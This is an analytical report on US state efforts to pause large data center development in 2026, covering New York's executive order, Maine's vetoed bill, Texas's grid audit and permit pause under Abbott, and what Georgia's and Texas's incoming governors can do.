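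The old rules apply to a pending application only if the department had declared it complete before July 14. The remaining applications, and any filed later, must wait. According to *New York Imposes One-Year Moratorium On Data Center Construction* (Kosek and Lee, 2026), the department can also make applicants state in writing whether a project relates to a data center, which makes it harder to get a permit for, say, a gas plant without mentioning the data center it will supply. The order doesn't mention permit renewals for sites already under construction, but Kosek and Lee advise builders to ask about them, since the department may interpret the order more broadly than its text.

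Hochul could do all this without the legislature because she was instructing departments whose heads she appoints. The order changes when staff will review applications but leaves what applicants have to prove the same, and the change in timing is its weak point in court. State law gives the department 15 days, in most cases, to tell an applicant whether an application is complete. If the department doesn't reply, the application counts as complete and the deadlines for a decision begin. A developer could argue that a governor can't suspend deadlines that the legislature set. In 1978, New York's highest court struck down financial disclosure rules that Governor Hugh Carey had imposed on state employees by executive order, because they went beyond what the legislature had authorized.

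The department could answer that, under the state's environmental review law, an application usually can't be complete until the project's own review has reached a certain stage, and that staff can ask for more information in the meantime. A developer would also find it awkward to argue that Hochul had defied a legislature that voted for a stricter moratorium, although an unsigned bill isn't law. No developer appears to have sued by early December. A lawsuit could easily last as long as the pause, and the developer would be suing an agency whose permits it still needs.

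New York's pause has no fixed deadline, according to Foley's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026), although it is usually described as lasting a year. It ends when the Department of Public Service, which staffs the state's utility commission, submits a final "generic environmental impact statement" and its findings. The statement covers a whole industry instead of one project, and it has to address energy demand, water, air quality, noise and the effects on disadvantaged communities. The public gets a hearing and a chance to comment. Hochul expects the process to take about a year, but the pause will last longer if the study runs late.

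The order gives state agencies other work too:

| Who | Task | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Public Service | Environmental study of the industry | No fixed date; Hochul expects about a year |
| Empire State Development, the state's economic development agency | Guidance for towns that negotiate payments and other benefits from developers | September 12, 2026 |
| Working group on grid connections | Report on connection problems and on who pays for upgrades | October 12, 2026 |
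| Department of Environmental Conservation | Report on whether the rules for water withdrawals need to change | July 14, 2027 |

The Department of Public Service must also consider a fund that data centers would pay into before they connect. Part of the money would go to grid improvements, and an insurance pool would cover equipment left idle if a data center closed early. AEP Ohio's minimum charges address the same risk.

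### The bill Hochul hasn't signed

New York's legislature had passed the Responsible Data Center Development Act on June 4, six weeks before the order. The act would stop state permits for one year for new data centers of 20 megawatts or more. It would also create separate electric and water rates for large data centers and impose renewable energy and labor requirements on sites as small as 5 megawatts. The state would have to hold a public hearing before granting a large project a permit, and the text published by the New York State Senate requires the data center to pay for the hearing. Foley reports that a Hochul staffer called the legislation complicated and said an order was the fastest way to act while talks continued.

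The order is milder than the bill in most respects, but it is stricter for some projects. DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026) explains that the order exempts projects with complete applications, whereas the bill would exempt projects that had started construction. A developer with a complete application who hasn't started building can therefore go ahead under the order but couldn't under the bill. The order does hold up a project already under construction if its application for another permit is incomplete, and the bill would exempt that project.

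The Senate passed the bill 44–16 and the Assembly passed it 102–39, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*. Both votes were just over two-thirds of the chamber's members (63 in the Senate and 150 in the Assembly), the share needed to override a veto. An override is unlikely, since New York's legislature rarely attempts one and its current term ends on December 31. The bill had not yet reached the governor's desk on December 2, according to Dalban (2026), in *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far*. New York's legislature often waits months before formally sending bills to the governor.

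Supporters of the bill have generally welcomed the order as a first step. Assembly member Kelles, in *Data Center Moratorium Executive Order Response*, is encouraged that the pause will last until the environmental review is complete. Some lawyers for developers prefer the order to the bill. Cuddy & Feder's *New York’s First in Nation Statewide Large Data Center Moratorium* argues that the bill would have discouraged investment in every kind of digital infrastructure, while the order focuses on the biggest sites and sets out a path to allowing them.

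### Maine's bill and the veto

Maine's legislature passed a statewide moratorium bill, LD 307, in April 2026, three months before New York's moratorium. Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill on April 24.

| | New York order | New York bill | Maine bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in early December | In force | Passed, unsigned | Vetoed |
| Size covered | 50 MW or more | 20 MW or more | 20 MW or more |
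| What stops | Discretionary permits from the environment department | State permits | Applications to towns and to state agencies |
| End | When the state finishes its study | After one year | November 1, 2027 |

Maine's bill differs most in the third row. It would have barred both towns and state agencies from accepting or approving applications, according to w.media's *Maine’s Governor vetoes LD 307 bill that halts new data center development* (2026). Barring towns in this way is preemption in the strict sense. Under New York's order, a town can still approve a project, but the project must then wait for its state permits.

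One town, Jay in western Maine, objected to the temporary ban and persuaded Governor Mills to veto it. Jay had spent two years attracting a $550 million data center to the site of the former Androscoggin paper mill, and the project was under contract and had several of its permits. NTD's *Maine Governor Vetoes Landmark Legislation to Temporarily Ban Data Centers* reports that Mills expected it to bring more than 800 construction jobs, at least 100 permanent jobs and substantial property tax revenue. Budion (2026), in *Gov. Mills vetoes landmark data center ban*, reports that lawmakers tried to add an exemption during the debate, but the final bill didn't include one.

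Mills called a moratorium "appropriate" given what large data centers had done to the environment and electricity rates in other states, according to the State of Maine's *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307*. In her veto letter, Mills (2026) wrote that she would have signed the bill if it had exempted the Jay project, and that the town, the county commissioners and the regional chamber of commerce had all asked her for that exemption.

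Melanie Sachs, the Democratic representative who sponsored the bill, called the veto "simply wrong." She argued that vetoing the bill to protect one project had consequences for all ratepayers and the state's grid and environment, according to Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Rejects First-in-Nation Bill Pausing Data Centers*. The Maine State Chamber of Commerce had asked for the veto. Nearly all Democratic legislators had voted for the bill, but its supporters were well short of the two-thirds needed to override the veto, according to Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Mills Vetoes Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026).

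The bill would also have set up a council to study how Maine could protect consumers and the environment. Mills planned to create a similar body by executive order, according to Maine Conservation's *Governor Mills vetoes bill to pause large scale AI data center development* (2026). She might also have tried to order a pause with the exemption she wanted, but no governor ordered a pause until July.

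### How similar bills failed

By July, lawmakers in fourteen states had introduced bills to restrict new data centers, according to *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (Data Center Watch, 2026). Only the Maine and New York legislatures passed a statewide moratorium.

Two Democrats in Georgia's Republican-controlled legislature, Representatives Ruwa Romman and Derrick Jackson, each proposed a moratorium in 2026. Lawmakers never seriously considered the idea, according to Newsday. Axios' *Data center fight hits Georgia politics* (2026) reports that the two bills were among roughly 20 data center measures that died that session. By then, more than a dozen Georgia counties had adopted their own moratoriums.

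Milder bills also failed. One would have kept households from paying for power plants and power lines built for data centers. Georgia Power, the state's largest electric utility, and the Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade group, strongly opposed it, and it failed in March, according to AJC's *Georgia lawmakers leave data center tax breaks intact, punt on energy costs* (2026). Weaker versions passed one chamber but not the other. Legislators also kept the state's data center tax breaks, although a state report had estimated that they would cost Georgia $2.5 billion in 2026. Opponents can block a bill in either chamber or at the governor's desk, which is probably the main reason all the pauses so far have come from governors.

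### Plans for 2027

The next test will be Georgia, where Governor-elect Keisha Lance Bottoms campaigned on a pause. In April she said that, if elected, she would ask for a statewide "pause in construction on data centers" (Capitol Beat, *Kemp touts data centers, calls AI scary but essential*, 2026). By September she was calling for a statewide pause on development and construction while officials studied the effects (Bunch, *Where they stand*, 2026). As mayor of Atlanta, Bottoms had helped advance a data center, but her campaign argued that it was much smaller than the campuses developers now propose.

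On December 6 Bottoms told state legislators that she would first sign an order pausing tax incentives for data centers. She also wants the legislature to repeal the sales tax exemption on data center equipment, which the outgoing governor, Brian Kemp, protected with a veto in 2024. She didn't mention the moratorium, but her aides say she still intends to impose it, according to *Data center crackdown emerges as Keisha Lance Bottoms’ first big test* (Bluestein, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026).

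Bottoms may not be able to impose a statewide moratorium by order. Bluestein and colleagues cite an analysis by the law firm Eversheds Sutherland that questions whether a Georgia governor has that power. The firm thinks a temporary or more targeted pause is possible, particularly if the legislature supports it. Local governments hold much of the authority over zoning and permits. Georgians elect their utility commissioners, so Bottoms can't simply tell the commission to delay grid connections. She could try Hochul's method and slow down state environmental permits. A law would be safer, but Republicans control the state Senate, and Hansen (2026) reports in *How will Georgia's data center deluge fare after midterm elections?* that they blocked attempts to pause the tax incentives in each of the past two years.

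In New Hampshire, Governor Kelly Ayotte wants to use the 2027 state budget to pause the building of new data centers for a time, according to Data Center Watch. Because the legislature has to pass a budget, the pause is more likely to get a vote there than in an ordinary bill. Democrats will control both chambers, which may also help Ayotte, a Republican, because Democrats elsewhere have been more willing to support moratoriums.

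The promises in several other states are vaguer. A Data Center Watch headline says several major markets "elected governors supporting moratoriums," but the text below it lists Texas, Georgia, Ohio, Michigan and New Mexico as states whose incoming governors want "development pauses or conditional restrictions." The second phrase is much broader, so the list doesn't show that Ohio, Michigan or New Mexico will have a moratorium. In Michigan, the candidates' positions didn't follow party lines. *AI Data Centers Top of Mind for Voters as Midterms Approach* (Lord, 2026) reports that in May the Democratic candidate Jocelyn Benson called for rules on data centers' use of water and electricity, while a Republican candidate, Tom Leonard, wanted a temporary moratorium. In Ohio, Republicans went into the election with large majorities in both chambers, and a Democratic governor who wants a moratorium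 law may well need their votes. New Mexico's legislature is Democratic, so a bill there would face less partisan resistance.

In Virginia, a senator has proposed a three-year moratorium, longer than any of the measures in New York or Maine. It is unlikely to pass, because the Democrats who control both chambers couldn't agree in 2026 to end a tax exemption for data centers, let alone stop construction in the industry's largest market. But every seat in the legislature is up for election in November 2027, and members may not want to spend the year defending data centers.

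Some governors want limits without a pause. In August, Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania imposed requirements that effectively block new projects facing local opposition, according to AJC's *How Georgia’s governor became the champion of its data center future* (2026). Wes Moore of Maryland proposed regulations in September but did not propose a pause or ban, according to Willis and Wintrode's *Facing data center backlash, Moore lays out a plan* (2026).

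| State | Plan | Does it need a law? | Legislature meets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia | Pause on construction | Perhaps not for a narrow pause; probably for a broad one | January 11 |
| Georgia | Repeal of the sales tax exemption | Yes | January 11 |
| New Hampshire | Temporary pause on construction | Yes, as part of the budget | January 6 |
| Virginia | Three-year moratorium | Yes | January 13 |
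| Ohio | Pause or conditions, not specified | Depends on the measure | January 4 |
| Michigan | Pause or conditions, not specified | Depends on the measure | January 13 |
| New Mexico | Pause or conditions, not specified | Depends on the measure | January 19 |
| Pennsylvania | Requirements that block projects facing local opposition | No, already imposed | January 5 |

### Arguments over a statewide pause

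A town's moratorium often sends the developer to the next town. Raphael Warnock, a Democratic US senator from Georgia, made this argument in August when he called for a moratorium in his state. Without rules from Congress, he said, communities and states "find themselves in a race to the bottom," according to The Current's *Warnock calls for data center moratorium in Georgia* (2026). A statewide moratorium would keep towns from undercutting one another.

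A state pause can also protect places that are too small to defend a refusal in court. In September 2025, four of the five board members in Saline Township, Michigan, rejected a $7 billion data center for OpenAI and Oracle. The developers' side accused the township of exclusionary zoning, and a month later the township accepted a settlement that allowed construction, Lord reports. A state has far more lawyers than a rural township and is harder to intimidate with a lawsuit.

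Developers can leave a state that pauses data centers, just as they can leave a town. How much a state's pause matters depends on the size of its market. New York's market is fairly small, and a pause there matters much less than one in a larger market would, according to Inside Climate News' *New York Becomes First State in the Nation to Pause*. Virginia, by comparison, had 11,275 megawatts of data centers in operation. Georgia would be a more serious loss to the industry than New York, since metro Atlanta had more data center space under construction in the first half of 2026 than anywhere else in the country. Even so, developers could look in Alabama or South Carolina instead, and Georgia would lose the tax revenue.

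The better argument for a pause is that it gives a state time to consider all the projects together. In May 2026, New York's grid operator had requests for nearly 12,000 megawatts of data centers, equivalent to about twenty-four 500-megawatt sites. More than 8,000 of those megawatts were requested in 2025. Twenty-four planning boards, each reviewing one site, could all reasonably conclude that the grid can cope, and all be wrong. Many of the requests are probably speculative or duplicates, but a town board can't tell which.

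Residents may also need time. When OpenAI announced a $20 billion data center in Effingham County, Georgia, it had already met with local officials and utilities, Kemp said. Residents had one day's notice of an open house. Beth Remmes of the environmental group Georgia Interfaith Power & Light attended but did not get a clear answer about how many diesel generators the site would have. A disclosure rule could fix this without stopping construction, but it would have to be in place before the next announcement.

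A pause is only useful if somebody writes the rules before it ends, and New York's order doesn't guarantee this. The pause ends when the state submits its study and findings, whether or not anyone has acted on them. The report on water withdrawals only has to assess whether new rules are needed. The rules that would affect household bills most, such as special rates for large customers, have to come from the utility commission. Earthjustice (2026), an environmental law group that supports the pause, calls the order "just a start" for this reason. It also wants Hochul to sign the legislature's bill, which would require the new rates. If the commission is slow, developers could be seeking permits again in late 2027 under much the same rules.

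Hochul could fix this by extending the order, but then developers would know even less about when they could build. Business groups already say the pause could hurt the state (Hughes and Chayes, 2026, *Business groups say Hochul's pause on data centers could hurt New York*). A fixed end date like Maine's is easier to plan around, but it gives opponents of regulation a reason to stall until the date arrives.

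However, an order that takes effect the day it is signed leaves no time for a rush of applications like the one before Arizona's tax freeze. New York's bill could set off a similar rush if it took a long time to become law, because developers could escape it by starting construction before it took effect.

Kemp's main objection is that a statewide pause also stops communities that want data centers. His example is Early County, in rural southwest Georgia, where an old sawmill had closed, eliminating 500 jobs. In a clip posted as Grabien's *Georgia Gov. Brian Kemp Calls State-Wide Data Center Moratoriums ‘Irresponsible’*, he says local people were "literally begging" him to help them get power for a data center. President Trump has gone further and said that communities that reject data centers risk becoming "backwards and poor," according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Warnock, Kemp clash over Georgia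 data center boom*.

Early County has a good case, but jobs are the weakest part of it. A large data center building employs about 50 people full time, according to the Virginia auditors, a tenth as many as the sawmill did. Tax revenue could matter much more, as it does in Jay. The amount of revenue a pause would cost the county depends on whether the developer waits. If the grid connection will take three years anyway, the developer may lose little by getting its air permit in the second year instead of the first. But if it has a site ready in another state, the county could lose the project for good.

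Supporters of a pause reply, as Sachs did about Jay, that ratepayers far from the host town may share the cost. But a rule requiring data centers to pay their own costs would address this complaint and let the town keep its project.

Mills's solution was to exempt the project in Jay, which had local support. This was fair to Jay, whose plans were well advanced, but the exemption would be hard to limit to one town. If every community that wants a data center gets one, the moratorium in effect only requires local consent. Shapiro's requirements in Pennsylvania already come close to that. Rick Jackson, the Republican who lost to Bottoms in Georgia, took a similar position. He opposed a moratorium but wanted every project to have local support and cover its full utility costs. A local consent rule would let Early County accept a data center even if the next county refused one. But unless the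 rule also made projects cover their full utility costs, the county that refused could still end up paying for part of its neighbor's power lines.

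## What did Governor Abbott's pause do in Texas?

Governor Greg Abbott paused data center approvals in Texas with two letters, one to the state's electricity regulators on August 3, 2026 about grid connections and one to its environment agency on September 21 about air and stormwater permits. The legislature wasn't due to meet until January. Abbott had been governor since 2015 and had appointed the commissioners at both agencies, which probably helps explain why they complied without a new law.

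A pause in Texas affects far more construction than one in New York, because Texas has about a quarter of the AI construction planned in the US, by CNN's count. In August ERCOT, the grid operator, was considering requests for about 474 gigawatts, roughly 90 percent of it for data centers, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026). Record demand on the Texas grid was 91.1 gigawatts, on July 22, Government Technology (2026) reports. Developers can't build all of what they requested, so the state had a good reason to find out which projects were real.

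### Abbott's change of position

Abbott had done a lot to attract the industry. In 2015 he signed a 20-year sales tax exemption for large data centers, and in November 2025, at an event with Google executives, he called Texas the "epicenter of AI development" (Mesa 2026, *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win*). Rural opposition grew in the following months. On June 10, Abbott told the Public Utility Commission of Texas (PUCT) to make data centers pay the full cost of the electric infrastructure they need. At a campaign stop on June 30, he called for keeping AI data centers out of rural neighborhoods and ending their tax break.

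The PUCT's chairman, Thomas Gleeson, replied on July 17 with a list of what the agencies had already done. He also asked the legislature for more authority over the industry, according to *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers* (Cobler, 2026). Senate Bill 6 had given the commission some new powers in 2025, but Gleeson evidently didn't think they were enough. Abbott ordered the audit 17 days after Gleeson's reply.

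### The audit of grid connections

In the August letter, Abbott told the PUCT and ERCOT to audit every data center seeking a grid connection before letting any more of them move forward. The audit was to cover each project's owners, tax breaks and other public money, power supply, water use and effects on neighbors. Any project that broke the rules "must be denied connection." One of his reasons was that some data centers had failed to comply with an earlier state survey of their water and power use.

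Abbott set no deadline. Gibson Dunn's *What Governor Abbott’s Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026) disputed the usual description of his letter, telling clients that the letter was not a moratorium on development. Jones Day couldn't tell from the letter whether a project could proceed once it had passed its own audit or had to wait for all the other projects' audits.

ERCOT settled much of this itself by setting up two reviews, described in its *Batch Zero Verification and Audit PUCT Presentation* (2026). The first checks whether projects of 75 megawatts or more qualify for Batch Zero, the one-time study that also mattered in the Hill County lawsuit. Staff can ask a developer for deeds, equipment orders and construction contracts, and can inspect some sites. A project that fails the check or doesn't respond loses its place in the study. The second, a "community impact review,"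 collects the information on Abbott's list from data centers and cryptocurrency mines of 25 megawatts or more.

Abbott's letter moved the first review earlier. According to Gibson Dunn, the Batch Zero rules already required that review, and ERCOT had planned to do it after sorting the projects into categories.

During that review, ERCOT stopped giving large data centers and crypto mines its final approval to draw power. Seventeen projects had completed every other ERCOT step. Their combined peak demand would reach 6,608 megawatts over five years, so this part of the pause could be expensive for their owners.

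The pause posed less risk to projects further from completion. ERCOT kept its April 9, 2027 deadline for the Batch Zero results for the time being. It also asked the PUCT for permission to keep up to 23 projects in its grid stability studies while the audit continued, so they could still power up in the first half of 2027. Sites between 25 and 75 megawatts could keep connecting during the pause. In April, 157 such sites had a total demand of about 8,766 megawatts.

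The checks were still worth doing. Developers have to submit a computer model of how their site will behave on the grid, and only about 18 percent of the first 290 models that ERCOT reviewed were acceptable. ERCOT can't judge whether connecting a site is safe until it has an acceptable model, though a poor model doesn't prove that a project is speculative.

Some companies welcomed Abbott's approach. By August 10, the data center operator Skybox and the bitcoin miner Mara were among those that had committed to his standards, according to *More Data Center Operators Commit to Abbott's Texas Standards* (Patel, 2026). The sharpest criticism came from Agriculture Commissioner Sid Miller, a fellow Republican. The Texas Tribune reported that he applauded the extra scrutiny but called the directive "all hat and no cattle" without legislation.

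### The pause on environmental permits

ERCOT can't delay a data center that never connects to its grid. Nexus Data Centers is building a campus south of Dallas for the AI company Anthropic with its own gas plant, which the developer told regulators would not connect to any utility. The plant still needs an air permit from the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ).

Abbott closed this gap in his September letter by telling TCEQ to issue no permits to data center projects until they had completed ERCOT's audit and a separate one by the Texas Water Development Board, which plans the state's water supply. Cobler reports that Abbott explained that TCEQ would need to consider the audit information when deciding on future applications.

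| | Grid pause | Permit pause |
|---|---|---|
| Date of letter | August 3 | September 21 |
| Recipients | PUCT and ERCOT | TCEQ |
| What stopped | Final approval to draw power, for data centers and crypto mines of 75 MW or more | Air and stormwater permits for data center projects |
| What continued | Connections for smaller sites and other kinds of customer | Construction under existing permits; some processing of applications |
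| End | When ERCOT finishes checking Batch Zero projects (report due December 10) | Notice from Abbott's office on November 13 |

Many developers already had their permits when the pause began. The research firm Cleanview, which checks the state's air permit database daily, counted 24 gigawatts of permitted on-site gas plants for data centers in mid-November, according to *Texas Just Started Approving Data Center Permits Again* (Thomas, 2026). TCEQ had approved 2.9 gigawatts of that in the previous few days, and Cleanview had seen no such approvals during the pause. So developers must have held permits for about 21 gigawatts before the pause, a quarter of the capacity of all gas plants operating in Texas. Only about 3 of the 24 gigawatts were operating or under construction.

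### Approvals that got through

In October, two advocacy groups, Public Citizen and FracTracker Alliance, searched TCEQ's records and found 35 permitting actions for data center projects since Abbott's letter. Baddour (2026), in *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds*, lists them by type:

| Action by TCEQ | Number |
|---|---|
| Put an application on a fast track or assigned an engineer | 14 |
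| Approved stormwater coverage for construction | 11 |
| Certified an emissions estimate | 7 |
| Issued a public notice | 3 |

Abbott's press secretary, Andrew Mahaleris, replied that the pause applied to approving permits, not to processing them, and that "no permits have been approved." That distinction is fair, and it covers at least the 17 actions in the first and last rows. But the stormwater approvals allow a builder to start clearing and grading land. TCEQ effectively conceded the point on October 20, when its spokesman said the agency had suspended the stormwater permits that Public Citizen had identified (Foxhall, 2026, *Watchdog group criticizes TCEQ for advancing data center permits*).

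Some data center projects got stormwater approvals despite the order, apparently because TCEQ accepted applications through an automated online system. Mahaleris also said TCEQ had taken no "proactive actions" to approve permits, which might be literally true of an automated approval. Mesa reports that TCEQ suspended 17 construction approvals in all. TCEQ then shut down the whole electronic filing system and required paper applications, which staff could check for a connection to a data center.

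Abbott's letter took effect immediately, before TCEQ had a reliable way to identify the applications it covered. On October 19, four weeks later, the agency told Abbott that staff were still screening pending applications. An outside group with access to public records found the problem, so secrecy about who is behind a project would make a pause like this harder to enforce.

### The end of the permit pause

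Abbott lost the election to Gina Hinojosa on November 3. Two days later, ERCOT told the PUCT that it had received replies about 433 of the 465 projects (93 percent) in the community impact review. On November 13, Abbott's office notified TCEQ that ERCOT had finished gathering the information. TCEQ was issuing permits again by November 16, eight weeks after Abbott told it to stop.

TCEQ said it had resumed its normal review and would judge applications under applicable state and federal laws. Public Citizen's *Lame-Duck Data Center Rush* (2026) accuses the agency of restarting without telling the public. The Gilmer Mirror's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026), a reprint of a Texas Tribune story, reports that the group called on the commissioners to resign and complained that nobody had published the audit's results or explained how TCEQ would use them.

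Hinojosa predicted during the campaign that Abbott would lift the pause on November 4, right after the vote. He lifted it nine days later. The timing looks bad for Abbott, but ERCOT's schedule partly supports the official explanation. In August, before the election, ERCOT planned to finish gathering information in October or November. A notice in mid-November fits that plan, and Abbott might have sent it even if he had won.

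Ending the pause before ERCOT had reported is harder to defend. Abbott's September letter can be read in two ways. He told agencies to wait until the information "is acquired," which had more or less happened by November 13. But he also told TCEQ to wait until ERCOT "completes its review," and ERCOT's report isn't due until December 10. TCEQ's explanation for restarting also leaves out the Water Development Board's audit, which was another of Abbott's conditions.

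Abbott had justified the pause by saying that TCEQ needed the audit information to decide on permits, but the agency began approving permits more than three weeks before the report was due. Even the finished report may not help much with some of these decisions. ERCOT sent its questions through utilities to projects that want a grid connection, so a data center that makes all its own power apparently would not have received them. ERCOT plans to name the projects that didn't reply, but only in a confidential version of the report.

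### The permits issued in November

One of the first approvals was an air permit for a gas plant at SpaceX's planned $24 billion data center near Brownsville, at the southern tip of Texas. The permit allows 35 temporary turbines with a capacity of about 750 megawatts, and eight permanent ones to replace them. Thomas reports that satellite images show SpaceX installing the temporary turbines before it had the permit.

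SpaceX's application caps nitrogen oxide emissions 1.14 tons below a federal permit threshold, according to The 956 Report's *35 Gas Turbines, One Data-Processing Code* (2026). The local government is unlikely to block the project. SpaceX employees make up most of the electorate in the city of Starbase, which had scheduled a hearing on a possible tax break for the project, according to Garcia's *SpaceX plans $24 billion data center project in Starbase* (2026).

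On November 19, TCEQ approved an even larger plant, with 620 gas engines producing up to 2,582 megawatts, for a campus that Vantage Data Centers is building for OpenAI. The new permit replaces one for 709 megawatts. The approval brought the new capacity approved that week to about 5 gigawatts, according to *Texas Clears the Way* (Thomas, 2026).

In August, before the permit pause, TCEQ estimated it would issue the OpenAI permit on December 15. It issued the permit 26 days before that date. The estimate may have been cautious, but the pause doesn't seem to have delayed this project. If staff kept working on applications and withheld only the final approval, the pause would have delayed permits due in October by a few weeks but not those due in December.

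Residents often have little chance to object once permitting begins. Texas lets some data centers register their emergency diesel generators with no individual public notice or hearing, and approves some power plants with lower emissions within weeks, according to the University of Houston Law Center's *What happens when an emerging industry decides to secede*. A pause can give opponents time to organize, but only if they know when it will end.

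### The weakness of a pause by letter

A governor can start a pause in a day by sending a letter. Abbott's office ended the permit pause just as easily, without a hearing or a vote. New York's pause is somewhat more durable, because permits can't resume until the state finishes its study, unless Hochul revokes her order.

Abbott's letters also did not change Texas law, so counties that lacked zoning power in July still lacked it in November. For places like Hill County, which had given up its own moratorium, the state's pause was a rare source of protection, but local officials had no say in when it ended. Jones Day noted that developers could still challenge the restrictions in court, though a lawsuit over the permit pause would barely have begun by the time the pause ended.

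The audit may be the more lasting result. Regulators now have answers about hundreds of projects in an industry that had partly ignored their earlier survey, and the legislature could use those answers to write the rules Gleeson asked for. ERCOT is due to file both its reports on December 10, and the PUCT plans to discuss them on December 17. The grid pause was apparently still in force in early December, since ERCOT had tied it to the eligibility check and the notice to TCEQ concerned only permits.

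TCEQ can keep approving gas plants until Hinojosa takes office on January 19. Thomas estimated on November 20 that it could approve another 4 to 8 gigawatts by then. Reaching 8 gigawatts depends partly on the commissioners' December 16 vote on requests for a hearing on a Chevron plant that would supply Microsoft. But analysts at the investment firm TD Cowen, whom Mesa quotes, expect "Abbott's lame-duck-permitting push" to make Democrats demand a firmer stand from Hinojosa, which would make an early deal between her and developers less likely.

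## What has Gina Hinojosa promised, and what can she do as governor?

Gina Hinojosa has promised to stop new data center approvals in Texas until the legislature passes laws to protect residents. When she takes office on January 19, 2027, she can send the agencies the same kind of letters Abbott sent. But his appointees will still run those agencies, and nearly everything else she has promised needs a new law.

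### The pledge

On July 23, 2026, Hinojosa, then a state representative from Austin, called on Abbott to sign an emergency order halting data centers until a legislative session "that puts Texans first," according to her campaign's release, *Hinojosa Calls on Greg Abbott to Put Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026). In a video on October 22, she pledged to issue a moratorium on all data center approvals herself if she won, according to The Dispute Index's *Hinojosa's pause on new Texas data center approvals* (2026). She told Abilene television station KTAB News that the moratorium would apply to "any new permits," Bickerton reports.

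Some coverage made the pledge sound broader than a moratorium on new permits. The Houston Chronicle reported in July that Hinojosa wanted to halt all data center construction, according to excerpts in her campaign's *Hinojosa Calls for Data Center Moratorium Until Abbott Convenes Legislature*. That would stop work even at sites that already have their permits, whereas a moratorium on new permits would not affect those sites or the gas plants that TCEQ has already approved, whether before Abbott's pause or since.

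The July release also listed six protections that Hinojosa wants the legislature to pass. As governor, she could make limited progress on some of them without a new law.

| Subject | What Hinojosa wants | What she could do without a new law |
|---|---|---|
| Labor | Data center companies hire skilled, licensed union workers | Very little |
| Secrecy | No nondisclosure agreements | Tell her own economic development staff not to sign them |
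| Household bills | Companies prove that households won't pay more for power or water | Press the PUCT to charge large customers more for the grid |
| Subsidies | An end to them | Stop offering incentives that her own office controls |
| Water | A data center's water contract becomes unenforceable if it threatens a community's supply | Very little |
| Local control | Texans decide "if and how" data centers come to their communities | Very little |

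Hinojosa's union requirement would be the hardest to enact. Texas law forbids employers to reject workers for belonging or not belonging to a union, and federal labor law generally stops a state from forcing private companies to use union labor. The legislature could more easily require licensed electricians and stricter inspections. Those rules would address her concern that workers die when companies cut corners on projects this large.

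A strict version of the rule on household bills might amount to a ban. The PUCT can make a data center pay for the power lines it needs, but Hinojosa also wants proof that households won't pay for new capacity. Most Texans get their electricity through a competitive market, where a large new customer can raise the price for everyone by using up the cheapest power. A developer could hardly prove in advance that this won't happen. Legislators would probably settle for a rule that is easier to check, such as requiring the data center to bring its own power supply.

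The water rule would apply only to contracts, so it wouldn't cover a data center that pumps groundwater from under its own land.

The pledge doesn't specify how many of the six protections the legislature has to pass before the moratorium ends. If the legislature ends subsidies but rejects the rest, Hinojosa will have to decide whether that is enough to end the moratorium.

### A softer tone after the election

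During the campaign, Hinojosa compared the industry to the Wild West and burned a copy of the tax break law in a video. Since winning, she has tried to reassure business. Mesa reports that she told CNN, "It is not that I hate data centers," and said she objected to how they take advantage of Texas. On Fox News she welcomed the idea of working with Elon Musk if Texans gained from it. Musk had spent about $224 million on Texas politics this election cycle, nearly all of it to help a Republican US Senate candidate.

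She hasn't withdrawn the pledge, though. On November 5 she told reporters that "we need to stop what we are doing with data centers" until Texans have protections (Quasim, 2026, *Texas Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa vows to halt data center expansion*).

### What a Texas governor can do alone

On her first day, Hinojosa can rescind or replace Abbott's directives. She can also choose the chairs of the PUCT and TCEQ from among their sitting commissioners, and nominate new commissioners as seats open. *Democrats' Victory in Texas Raises Potential for Environmental Reform* (Martin and Baddour, 2026) cites the power to appoint new environmental regulators as a reason to expect change.

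That change is likely to be slow. The PUCT has five commissioners and TCEQ has three, all with staggered six-year terms. One TCEQ term ends every two years, next on August 31, 2027, so Hinojosa won't have appointed a majority of TCEQ's commissioners until late summer 2029, unless a commissioner leaves early or the Senate rejects one of Abbott's recent choices.

She can't speed this up by firing people, because a Texas governor can remove only her own appointees, and only with the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. Her nominees need the same two-thirds vote to be confirmed. If all 31 senators are present, that means 21 votes, including at least six from Republicans.

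Hinojosa can also call special sessions of up to 30 days and choose their subjects. During the campaign she wanted Abbott to call one on data centers. The regular session will already be under way when she takes office, so this power will matter mainly if legislators have not passed the laws she wants by the time that session ends on May 31.

### Could she order agencies to withhold permits?

Hinojosa can ask TCEQ and the PUCT to act, but she probably can't compel them. In 2022, Abbott sent a letter directing the state's child welfare agency to investigate some medical treatments for transgender children as abuse. The Texas Supreme Court found that the agency had no legal duty to follow it, because no statute gave the governor control over its investigations. TCEQ and the PUCT are in a similar position, with their own commissioners and duties set by statute. Abbott's pause worked because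 commissioners he had appointed went along with it, and Hinojosa will be asking those same commissioners.

In July Hinojosa told The Associated Press that as governor she would block a permit if a data center wasn't a good deal for Texans or residents hadn't had a say, according to a story in Fortune (2026). This would be even harder than a general pause, because the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality decides on permits and can't normally refuse one for either of those reasons.

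Even commissioners who wanted to help Hinojosa would need a legal reason to delay permits. The Texas Clean Air Act requires TCEQ to grant a construction permit within a reasonable time once the applicant meets the standards, and an applicant can ask a court to make the agency act. Abbott's permit pause lasted eight weeks, and he could argue that the agency was waiting for information. If Hinojosa's pause lasted until new laws took effect on September 1, it would run for 32 weeks. A developer could argue that the statute doesn't allow TCEQ to delay a permit while it waits for a law that may never pass.

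Hinojosa said in July that a governor could issue an "emergency executive order," which is true in some circumstances. The Texas Disaster Act gives a governor's orders the force of law, but only during a declared disaster, and declaring one requires severe damage or an imminent threat of it. The declaration lapses after 30 days unless the governor renews it. The act covers drought, so she might have a case for an order in a county where a data center would compete with a town for scarce water. A statewide order based on electricity bills would be much harder to defend.

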